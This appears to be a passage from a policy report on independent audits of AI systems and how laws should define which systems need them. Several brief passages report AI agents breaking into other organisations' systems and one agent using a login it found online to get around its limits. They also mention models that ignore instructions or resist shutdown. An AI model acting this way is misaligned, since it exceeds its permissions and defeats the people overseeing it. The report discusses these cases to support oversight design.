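Few laws yet require an outside check of an advanced model, and none of those discussed below requires an outsider's approval before a general-purpose model is deployed.

| Measure | What the outsider examines | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
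| SB 315 (Illinois) | Whether the developer complies | Every year | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Every year | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months | Bill |
| EU Code of Practice | The model's systemic risks | Before release, with exceptions | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
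| White House accord | Safety practices | No time reported | Voluntary |

Compliance with a safety framework is a weak test if the developer wrote the framework, because a company that promises little can easily comply. The FRONTIER Act bill would address this for the very largest developers by having verifiers judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on that response. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model, including one in internal use, but only if a catastrophic risk was imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

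A developer that releases a new model every two months could release three between one six-monthly report and the next. Verifiers would have to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, so they could respond to a new model before the next scheduled report. But they might not reach that conclusion until after the model had been released.

Under the bill, a company's duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the government first licenses an organisation with room for a client, or 90 days after the company becomes large enough to be covered, whichever is later. If no suitable organisation applied for a licence, the duty would never begin.

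The bill may change considerably. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it would bring the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, which could remove Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place. By December, Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build new models, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

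California has focused on the auditors, though developers still do not have to hire them. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report misconduct. SB 813, introduced the same year, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have used certification as a defence in injury lawsuits.

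Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not appoint anyone suitable. In the second case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission's AI Office has been working with experts on what qualifications and independence to require. Without such requirements, a developer has a lot of freedom to decide that nobody suitable exists.

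The White House accord of September 2026 is the weakest of these measures. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). TVN24 notes that the accord has no means of enforcement. A company could give an auditor three weeks with the public interface and truthfully say that it had kept its pledge.

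### What outside checks have achieved so far

The EU's Digital Services Act provides the longest experience with mandatory audits of large digital services. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor may not sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit, audit the same company for more than ten years running, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion on each duty. The company must publish the report and, if the opinion is not fully positive, respond to the recommendations within a month.

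The first reports, published in late 2024, found failures at several platforms and gave outsiders details that companies had not previously published. But a platform gets the same negative overall opinion whether it fails one minor duty or most of its duties, so these opinions are of little use for comparing platforms. Critics also pointed out that the companies choose their auditors and supply many of the benchmarks. Nobody had defined an adequate assessment of a risk to elections, for instance, so an auditor could confirm that a platform had carried one out without judging its quality. An audit of institutional harm would have the same weakness unless the law set the standard for passing.

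Checks of AI models have mostly been voluntary. In September 2026, more than 100 evaluators said in an open letter that they lacked what they needed to verify that AI systems are safe. Evaluators have an interest in asking for more money and access, but the two companies that spoke to NPR partly agree. They said the science of evaluation is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and then to groups of agents.

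Governments can also obstruct a checker. The United States stopped American developers from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only in autumn 2026.

Outside researchers have nevertheless found things that companies had not disclosed. NPR reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, independent researchers discovered further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which they say the company knew about and kept quiet. But investigating past events, as these researchers did, is a different skill from predicting how a new system will behave, and there is less evidence that evaluators can make such predictions.

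### What a check for institutional harm would add

A check for institutional harm could rely less on prediction than a test for hacking skill does. An evaluator testing hacking skill has to guess how the result will carry over to untested networks, but an examiner who runs a new system with one benefits agency can measure late payments there directly. Such a check would add three parts to the model tests: a stress test, a trial in which the agency works without the system, and a limit on the system's permissions.

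In the stress test, the agency would run a copy of its software and records while examiners introduced faults. The faults should include a complete stop and an error that leaves the system running. For example, the agency that receives 10,000 claims a week and lets AI decide 8,000 of them might install a faulty update that makes the software wrongly refuse a tenth of those 8,000. If nobody noticed for five weeks, there would be 4,000 wrong refusals. If three-quarters of them were appealed and the appeals office could handle 200 more cases a week than usual, it would need 15 weeks to clear the extra appeals.

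If staff noticed the fault after one week, there would be 600 extra appeals, which the office could clear in three weeks. Examiners should therefore measure how long staff take to notice a hidden fault, as well as how they respond once they know. The agency could do better still by recording every decision and the software version that made it. It could then run all 40,000 affected claims through the corrected software without waiting for appeals. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, similarly argues that oversight of developers begins too late without records made at the time.

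An examiner learns little from a trial of working without the system until staff have begun to leave, so the approval should have conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. An approval could cover only the model version and permissions the examiner tested, and lapse if the agency's staff can no longer decide 9,000 claims a week unaided. If the agency cut its staff until they could decide only 6,000, it would have to stop using the software for new claims, rehire, or ask for another check.

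Limiting what a system is permitted to do reduces the damage from faults that testing missed. An agency could let its software stop up to 200 payments a day without an official's approval. A fault that lasted five working days would then stop at most 1,000 payments, whereas without the limit it could stop all 10,000 due that week. The payment computers must enforce the limit, because the model might not follow an instruction to stay within it. The checker should also look for ways around the limit, since at least one of OpenAI's agents used a login it had found online.

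None of this works directly when people use AI against an institution that has not bought it. A court, for example, cannot run a stress test with every company whose chatbot might write a lawsuit. But a regulator could run one exercise with a copy of a court's registry, measure how many additional filings the clerks can process, and publish the result. Each developer could then compare that capacity with the filings it expects its product to add. The regulator would have to add up the developers' estimates, because ten products could exceed the court's capacity together even if none would alone.

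### Cost, delay, secrecy and captured auditors

The cost of a check depends heavily on its depth. In the earlier comparison of a loose rule with a tight one, each check cost $5 million and the break-even loss was $75 million. At $1 million a check, roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit, the break-even loss falls to $15 million. If the cheaper check detected a dangerous system only 60 per cent of the time, the break-even loss would rise to $25 million.

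An AAL-1 audit would cost the company that earns $30 million a year from claims software between 1 and 2 per cent of a year's revenue. Each of its 12 state customers would also have to hold its own exercise. If 30 officials in one state spent two weeks on it, at $2,000 a week each, their time would cost $120,000, which is a modest sum for a state agency. The states could share the results of a single model test.

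Delay may matter more to developers than price. The 30 days of testing that Demis Hassabis proposed would allow an AAL-1 audit but not an AAL-2 audit, which takes months. An auditor who already works with the company can shorten the wait by examining its staff, records and test environments in advance, leaving only the new model for the last few weeks. Security fixes should not have to wait for an audit, because an agency running software with a known vulnerability is already in danger. The auditor could examine the fixes afterwards.

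The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, accepts outside assessments only "where appropriate". It sees them as a way to confirm a company's own findings and add expertise (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Companies know their models best, and a careless outsider could leak a model or a method for misusing it. But if developers decide when a check is appropriate, the most worrying systems might not get one.

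Secrecy can also keep a check from being useful to the people who need it. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let companies remove sensitive passages from the published report. The Under Secretary and the attorney general could see the full version, but a state agency that relied on the model would have no right to. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The government's framework for that access is also confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, accepts that some parts may need to stay secret but asked the president to publish the rest. The tests should often stay secret, but the rules on who gets access and what happens after a bad result rarely need to.

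The hardest objection to answer is that auditors will come to serve the companies they audit. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. AI evaluators may be even easier to influence, because they are mostly small non-profits assessing some of the richest companies in the world. Critics told the Associated Press that these companies are trying to set the terms of their own oversight (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

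Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would make an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum would bring in the first contributions. That would be quick, but an evaluator that upset the whole industry could still lose its income. A compulsory fee, which a regulator collects and uses to pay the auditors it assigns, would remove that pressure. But it would also give the regulator more power, which is a problem if the government wants a particular system approved.

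Supporters of competing private verifiers rely on licensing to keep the verifiers honest. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act. This rewards thoroughness, but it may also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault, which would make the serious ones hard to find. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except when their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, fear of lawsuits might keep good firms out of the market. But an agency that lost its records because of a verifier's carelessness would have no claim against the verifier.

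## Combining the tests into one definition

No single trigger identifies every system that could destabilise an institution, so a law has to combine several. How it combines them affects which systems it covers as much as the cut-off values do.

### Five ways to combine triggers

In the table, A and B stand for any two trigger quantities, each with its own cut-off.

| Method | Rule | Where something similar exists |
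|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | Check the system if A or B is above its cut-off | Anthropic's draft bill covers companies with enough AI revenue or enough research spending |
| All are required | Check the system only if A and B are both above their cut-offs | SB 53's heavier duties depend on both computing power and revenue |
| Screen, then tests | If A is above a low cut-off, measure B, and check the system if B is too high | OpenAI runs cheap automated tests before slower studies |
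| Weighted score | Check the system if (weight × A) + (weight × B) reaches a total | The Basel score for banks |
| Designation | Check the system if a regulator so decides after considering A, B and other evidence | The UK's critical third parties |

Suppose that developers release 1,000 systems a year, 20 of them dangerous. Each of two tests catches 80 per cent of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones, and the tests' mistakes are unrelated. If the law requires a check when either test flags a system, it catches about 19 dangerous systems and produces about 186 false alarms. If it requires a check only when both tests flag a system, the false alarms fall to about 10, but the law catches only about 13 dangerous systems.

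Different triggers often misclassify the same systems. A training compute threshold and a hacking test would both miss modest software that processes claims, so joining them with "or" would not catch it. A second trigger adds most when it measures something quite different, such as how much institutions depend on the system.

Whether a law joins its tests with "and" or "or" can greatly change which systems it covers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover existing models, since OpenAI's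 agents have entered other organisations' systems. If a model had to meet every criterion, the ban would exempt one that could hack and resist shutdown but could not speed up AI research.

A screen followed by tests works like a rule that requires both, because evaluators test only the systems that the screen flags. This costs less than testing every system. Suppose a cheap screen of 1,000 systems catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and flags 30 per cent of the harmless ones, and evaluators apply one of the tests above to those it flags. They run 313 tests, catch about 15 dangerous systems and produce 29 false alarms. Testing all 1,000 would catch only one more dangerous system and produce 98 false alarms.

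With a weighted score, a low value on one trigger can offset a high value on another. If capability and dependence each count for half, claims-processing software that scores 10 out of 100 for capability and 95 for dependence totals 52.5. A cut-off of 60 would miss it, just as the Basel score can miss a bank that dominates a single service.

### How the AI Act mixes a number with judgement

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent "capabilities or an impact". Training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that it has high-impact capabilities, so training compute is not a separate condition.

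The developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the evidence is too weak, the Commission must reject the argument and the model keeps its classification. Placing the burden of proof on the developer is reasonable because it knows the model best.

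The article does not explain what a good rebuttal would contain. A developer might show that its model is far behind the best ones despite the computation used to train it, perhaps because the training went badly. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient, so a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might also escape classification. Copying that approach would cause trouble in a law that requires a check, because the regulator would have to examine a model's safeguards before deciding whether the check was required. The exemption would also have to end if the developer published the weights.

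Under Annex XIII, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. According to DATUREX's *Recital 113*, these alerts add to the AI Office's monitoring, and the Commission can designate a model that its developer failed to report. The Commission has said provisionally that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents. Those criteria would suit intrusion, which depends on an agent's permissions.

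After a designation under Annex XIII, the developer must wait six months before it can request a reassessment, and it must give detailed new reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a rebuttal or act on an alert. A law that delayed deployment until the regulator had decided would need to set a deadline for that decision.

It is unclear whether any developer has yet rebutted the presumption or the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII. The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should show any designations. A successful rebuttal would be harder to notice, because the model would not be on the list.

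Read literally, the word "impact" in Article 51 would let the Commission designate a modest model whose effects were large enough. Hacker and colleagues doubt this because they think the Annex XIII criteria remain tied to a definition of systemic risk that covers only the most advanced models. If they are right, the Commission would struggle to designate ordinary claims software, however many agencies used it.

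### Three candidate definitions

The three definitions below serve the same purpose and require independent verification before deployment. They use the broader definition, under which deployment begins when a system can first act outside a closed test. The limits for destabilisation are the amounts and durations in the working definition. The other numbers are invented, except those borrowed from existing laws.

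- **Fixed rule:** A system needs verification if its model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or if the developer expects at least 45 million people a month to use products built on that model. The developer must report both figures 90 days before deployment.
- **Screen plus tests:** Evaluators must test a system if its model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, if 10 million people a month will use it, or if a public body or bank will use it for more than a tenth of its decisions in a listed function. The system needs verification if any of three things is true. Evaluators cannot rule out that it would break into a copy of a public body's network in at least 5 per cent of attempts. It would add more filings or claims than an institution has spare capacity to handle. Or, with the system switched off, staff could not keep the function within the limits for destabilisation.
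- **Designation:** The regulator may require verification of any system whose use, misuse or failure could plausibly push a listed institution past the limits for destabilisation. It must consider the system's abilities and permissions, how many institutions use the same model, and whether they could work without it. Public bodies and banks must register AI systems before using them, and anyone may send the regulator evidence. The developer has 30 days to respond. The designation lapses unless the regulator publishes its reasons within 90 days.

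### Six systems

The next table describes six invented systems. Five of them could destabilise an institution.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Users | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable model sold to 50 firms | 3 × 10²⁶ | 20,000 employees | It can break into well-defended networks |
| Mid-sized open-weight model | 8 × 10²⁴ | Unknown | One group uses it to run 3 million fake accounts, and an election result stays in dispute |
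| Modest model deciding one country's welfare claims | 2 × 10²⁴ | 20 officials | Without it, staff could decide only 40 per cent of claims |
| Chatbot for practising languages | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1 billion | None that would stop an institution from working |
| Model advising trading desks at 60 banks | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2,000 traders | The banks may all sell government bonds on the same day, which would force the central bank to step in |
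| Unreleased model running 5,000 agents inside its developer | 4 × 10²⁶ | None outside the company | The agents can reach the internet and break into public computers |

The three definitions would treat them as follows.

| System | Fixed rule | Screen plus tests | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sold to 50 firms | Caught | Caught | Probably caught late |
| Open-weight model | Miss | Miss | Miss |
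| Welfare model | Miss | Caught | Caught |
| Language chatbot | False alarm | Cleared after testing | Probably left alone |
| Trading model | Miss | Miss | Caught |
| Unreleased model | Caught | Caught | Probably a miss |

The fixed rule doesn't cover the welfare model because it doesn't measure the decisions a system makes or how much institutions depend on it. Legislators could add a third threshold, such as making half of a public body's decisions. This would cover the welfare model, but also software that issues most of a country's fishing licences. Lowering the compute cut-off to the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP would cover the trading model, but not the welfare or open-weight models.

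The fixed rule produces a false alarm for the chatbot, which has a billion users but only helps them practise languages. Under the second definition, its number of users would trigger tests, which it would pass. A regulator with the power to designate systems probably wouldn't designate it either, unless ministers wanted to look tough on a famous product. If the developer let the chatbot draft lawsuits, it would be a different system and would need new tests.

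The trading model passes all three tests in the second definition because it cannot hack, it files nothing, and the traders could manage without it tomorrow. Switching it off would not reveal the danger, which arises while it is working. Evaluators would need a joint exercise in which they gave the model each bank's holdings and the same fall in prices, then counted how many of the 60 banks it advised to sell. The regulator can still designate the model, because the rule lets it consider how many banks use a model and the register shows that all 60 use this one.

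Designation works badly for systems that nobody outside the developer knows about. No register lists the agents inside the developer, so the regulator would have to hear about them from a whistleblower or a victim. It might learn from the press about the model sold to 50 firms, but by then the firms could already be using it. The first two definitions cover both models if the developer reports honestly. If the law defined deployment as giving third parties access, as SB 53 does, none of the three definitions would cover the unreleased model.

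None of the definitions covers the open-weight model. It is too small for either compute cut-off, and the developer cannot count its users. Lowering the compute screen to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would send the model to evaluators, but they would find no unusual ability and no institution that relied on it. The regulator could designate the model once the fake accounts appeared, but could not recall the copies. Social media companies have a better chance of stopping this campaign because they can look for accounts that behave alike.

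The second and third definitions lead to different mistakes on the six invented cases. A law that used both would cover four of the five dangerous systems and exclude the chatbot. Six invented cases cannot show which definition would work best in practice.

### Fixed rules and judgement

With a fixed rule, a developer can work out early whether the law covers its system, and a regulator has a simple case to defend in court. The EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its listing as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act (Stanescu 2026, *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*), while the American council that designated MetLife lost its case. The two disputes arose under different legal systems, but a company has less room to argue about a count of users than about a forecast of what its failure would do.

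The case for judgement is that legislators cannot list every danger in advance. The designation rule covers the trading model even though no one wrote a test for 60 banks selling together. It also lets the regulator leave out a harmless system that exceeds a numerical threshold.

The choice depends largely on who has the information. Developers know how much computation they used and what their agents do internally, so a fixed rule or a presumption can require them to come forward. Developers and banks may not know how many banks use the same model through different suppliers, so a regulator with a register is better placed to see that danger.

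### Political choices in technical language

Critics of the EU's systemic-risk rules object that vague terms give officials and companies political power. They argue that terms such as "civic discourse" have no objective meaning, so whoever applies them must choose between competing values. EU law reserves such choices for the legislature, so the critics conclude that legislators may not leave them to the Commission or to the companies it supervises.

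The legal scholar Andrea Palumbo, whom Hacker and colleagues cite, asks how much political discretion these rules delegate and to whom. I-CONnect's *Delegated powers, political choices* warns that without objective criteria, decisions may become arbitrary and weaken the separation of powers. Under case law that began with the EU court's Meroni ruling in 1958, the legislature may delegate powers that judges can review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to balance conflicting interests.

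Griffin (2025), in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, shows how this can happen. The Act's articles on systemic risk do not mention disinformation, which appears only as an example in the introductory recitals. Yet experts and officials came to treat it as one of the main systemic risks, while researchers still disagreed about how much it affects people's political views. When the war in Gaza began, Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, publicly urged platforms to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content. Civil society groups, and reportedly some of the Commission's own staff, feared that he was encouraging companies to suppress views that officials disliked.

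The claim that the terms have no objective meaning is convincing for "civic discourse" but much less so for a rule about the share of benefit payments that arrive late. Somebody still has to choose which institutions deserve protection, but legislators can do that by writing the list and the limits into the law. The legal claim is untested because the EU's top court has not yet applied these principles to rules on managing risk.

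The critics also worry most about what companies do to reduce risks, such as removing lawful posts. A rule about which systems need a check doesn't directly restrict anyone's speech, but a government could misuse it to hold back an unwelcome chatbot until after an election. Published reasons, a short deadline and a quick appeal would make such misuse harder in a country with independent courts.

Griffin (2024) argues in *What do we talk about when we talk about risk?* that the EU's approach strengthens the power of companies and states to decide which harms count. Clear wording would not fully address this criticism, because companies have more money and experts than most of their critics, and regulators depend on company data. The designation rule lets anyone submit evidence, but this would help only if court clerks and claimants' groups had the time and money to gather it. A regulator could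 pay for some of that work and publish an answer to each serious submission.

### Protection for established companies

A check costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one, so a threshold could protect established developers from competition. How much it does so depends on the trigger. A cut-off of 10²⁶ FLOP spares most newcomers because few companies can afford such a training run, but a dependence trigger affects anyone who sells important software to a public agency, including the small supplier of claims software.

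Exempting small companies would leave out some developers whose systems could threaten institutions. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size because small developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also be small by measures such as headcount. A headcount rule could exempt these companies while covering a large company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

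A check can also protect the current supplier from competition. When its contract ends, the agency can renew it at once, while a rival's software must wait months for approval. The agency could start the checks early and pay for those of two finalists. The second audit would add about $1 million to the cost of the tender, which might be worth paying to keep a second supplier in the market.

### Staying just below the line

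For a long time, many duties on French employers began at 50 employees, and far more firms had 49 employees than 50. AI developers could also stay just below a threshold. A developer planning to use 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP could cut its training compute by 2 per cent, avoid the check under the fixed rule and still have almost the same model. There is little evidence yet of how often developers do this, partly because the thresholds are new.

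With some triggers, a company can get below the cut-off only by reducing the danger, so gaming them does no harm. For example, an agency could avoid a check under the dependence test only by keeping enough staff to decide claims by hand, which is what the law is meant to achieve. Legislators should prefer such triggers where they exist.

Splitting a project is another way to avoid a threshold. A developer could train two models with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and make them work together as one system. Neither model would reach a threshold of 10²⁶, but their combined total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. The law should therefore add up the computation used to train all the models in a system. It should also count affiliated companies together, as the proposed FRONTIER Act does.

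The tests fail if companies decide for themselves whether they are covered and the regulator never hears from those that decide they are not. The law could require every developer above half the cut-off to report its figure, while still requiring the check only at the full cut-off. The regulator would then know which developers were just below the cut-off and could designate a worrying model anyway, which would make stopping at 99 per cent of the cut-off less attractive.

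### Who may change the numbers, and how fast

Fixed numbers go out of date, and so do definitions that refer to the newest models. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". When progress slows, it also becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced. Defining the harm without mentioning the type of model avoids both problems, but the cut-offs for the triggers still need regular updates.

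Ordinary legislation is too slow for most updates. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026. That is quick for an EU law, but if the computation behind the most advanced models doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of about 2.5 in that time. A delegated act is quicker, though the Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that by three more. Article 52 also lets the Commission use delegated acts to update the Annex XIII criteria, so it can change what the Act measures as well as the numerical thresholds.

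A reasonable division of powers would be:

| What changes | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| The protected institutions and the limits for destabilisation | The legislature | As fast as ordinary legislation allows |
| The trigger quantities, cut-off values and required tests | The regulator, within bounds set by the legislature | Every year, and within six months if evidence changes |
| Whether one particular system needs a check | The regulator, with a right of appeal | Within days in an emergency, but only for 90 days unless the regulator confirms it with reasons |

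This keeps the political choices with elected representatives, as the Meroni principle requires, and leaves the technical ones to people who can act sooner. The regulator must be able to raise or lower a cut-off. A lower cut-off could apply to developers who have already spent $100 million on training, so they would need notice, perhaps 90 days. If one model looked dangerous during that period, the regulator could designate it.

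Regulators may not use their power to update a threshold, as the Commission's delay over its compute threshold shows. Legislators could set a date by which the regulator must renew or replace each threshold. Halving the threshold if the regulator missed that date would give developers a reason to help it finish on time, whereas letting the threshold expire would give them a reason to delay the review.

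### Regulating users or strengthening institutions instead

Perhaps the most serious objection to a check before deployment is that whether an AI system paralyses a court depends largely on the court. Better procedures would protect the court from every chatbot, including those people have already downloaded, while a check would cover only new ones. The objectors would therefore rather spend the money on institutions and on rules for the people who use AI.

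They are mostly right about overload and fake accounts, because free models can already write lawsuits and social media posts. Hiring more clerks would help a court more than delaying the next model would.

When an institution uses the software itself, the two approaches are hard to separate. The check on the welfare model would take place at the agency and measure whether its staff can manage without the model. That is already a rule for a user of AI, and it makes the agency more resilient. The check adds a deadline, because the agency has to prove its staff can manage before it hands over the claims.

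The objection is weaker for intrusion. Suppose a country has 10,000 local public bodies and each needs $500,000 to bring its computer security up to a decent standard. The total would be $5 billion, while checking 20 advanced models at $5 million each would cost $100 million a year. Better security is still worthwhile, since it also stops human criminals, but it could take many years. Checks on the most capable models could begin sooner, and public bodies would learn from them which kinds of attack to prepare for first.

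Rules for individual users would also miss the trading model, because no bank does anything wrong by taking good advice from a popular product. The danger can be seen only by comparing all 60 banks, and no bank has the data or much reason to compare them.

American legislators are considering alternatives to a check. Crowell & Moring lists proposals to give local governments training and resources to protect essential services, and two bills that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Lawsuits may compensate a company that can prove its losses, but they would help courts and elections less, because much of the damage there can't be measured in money. The firm expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain, so local agencies cannot yet rely on this support.
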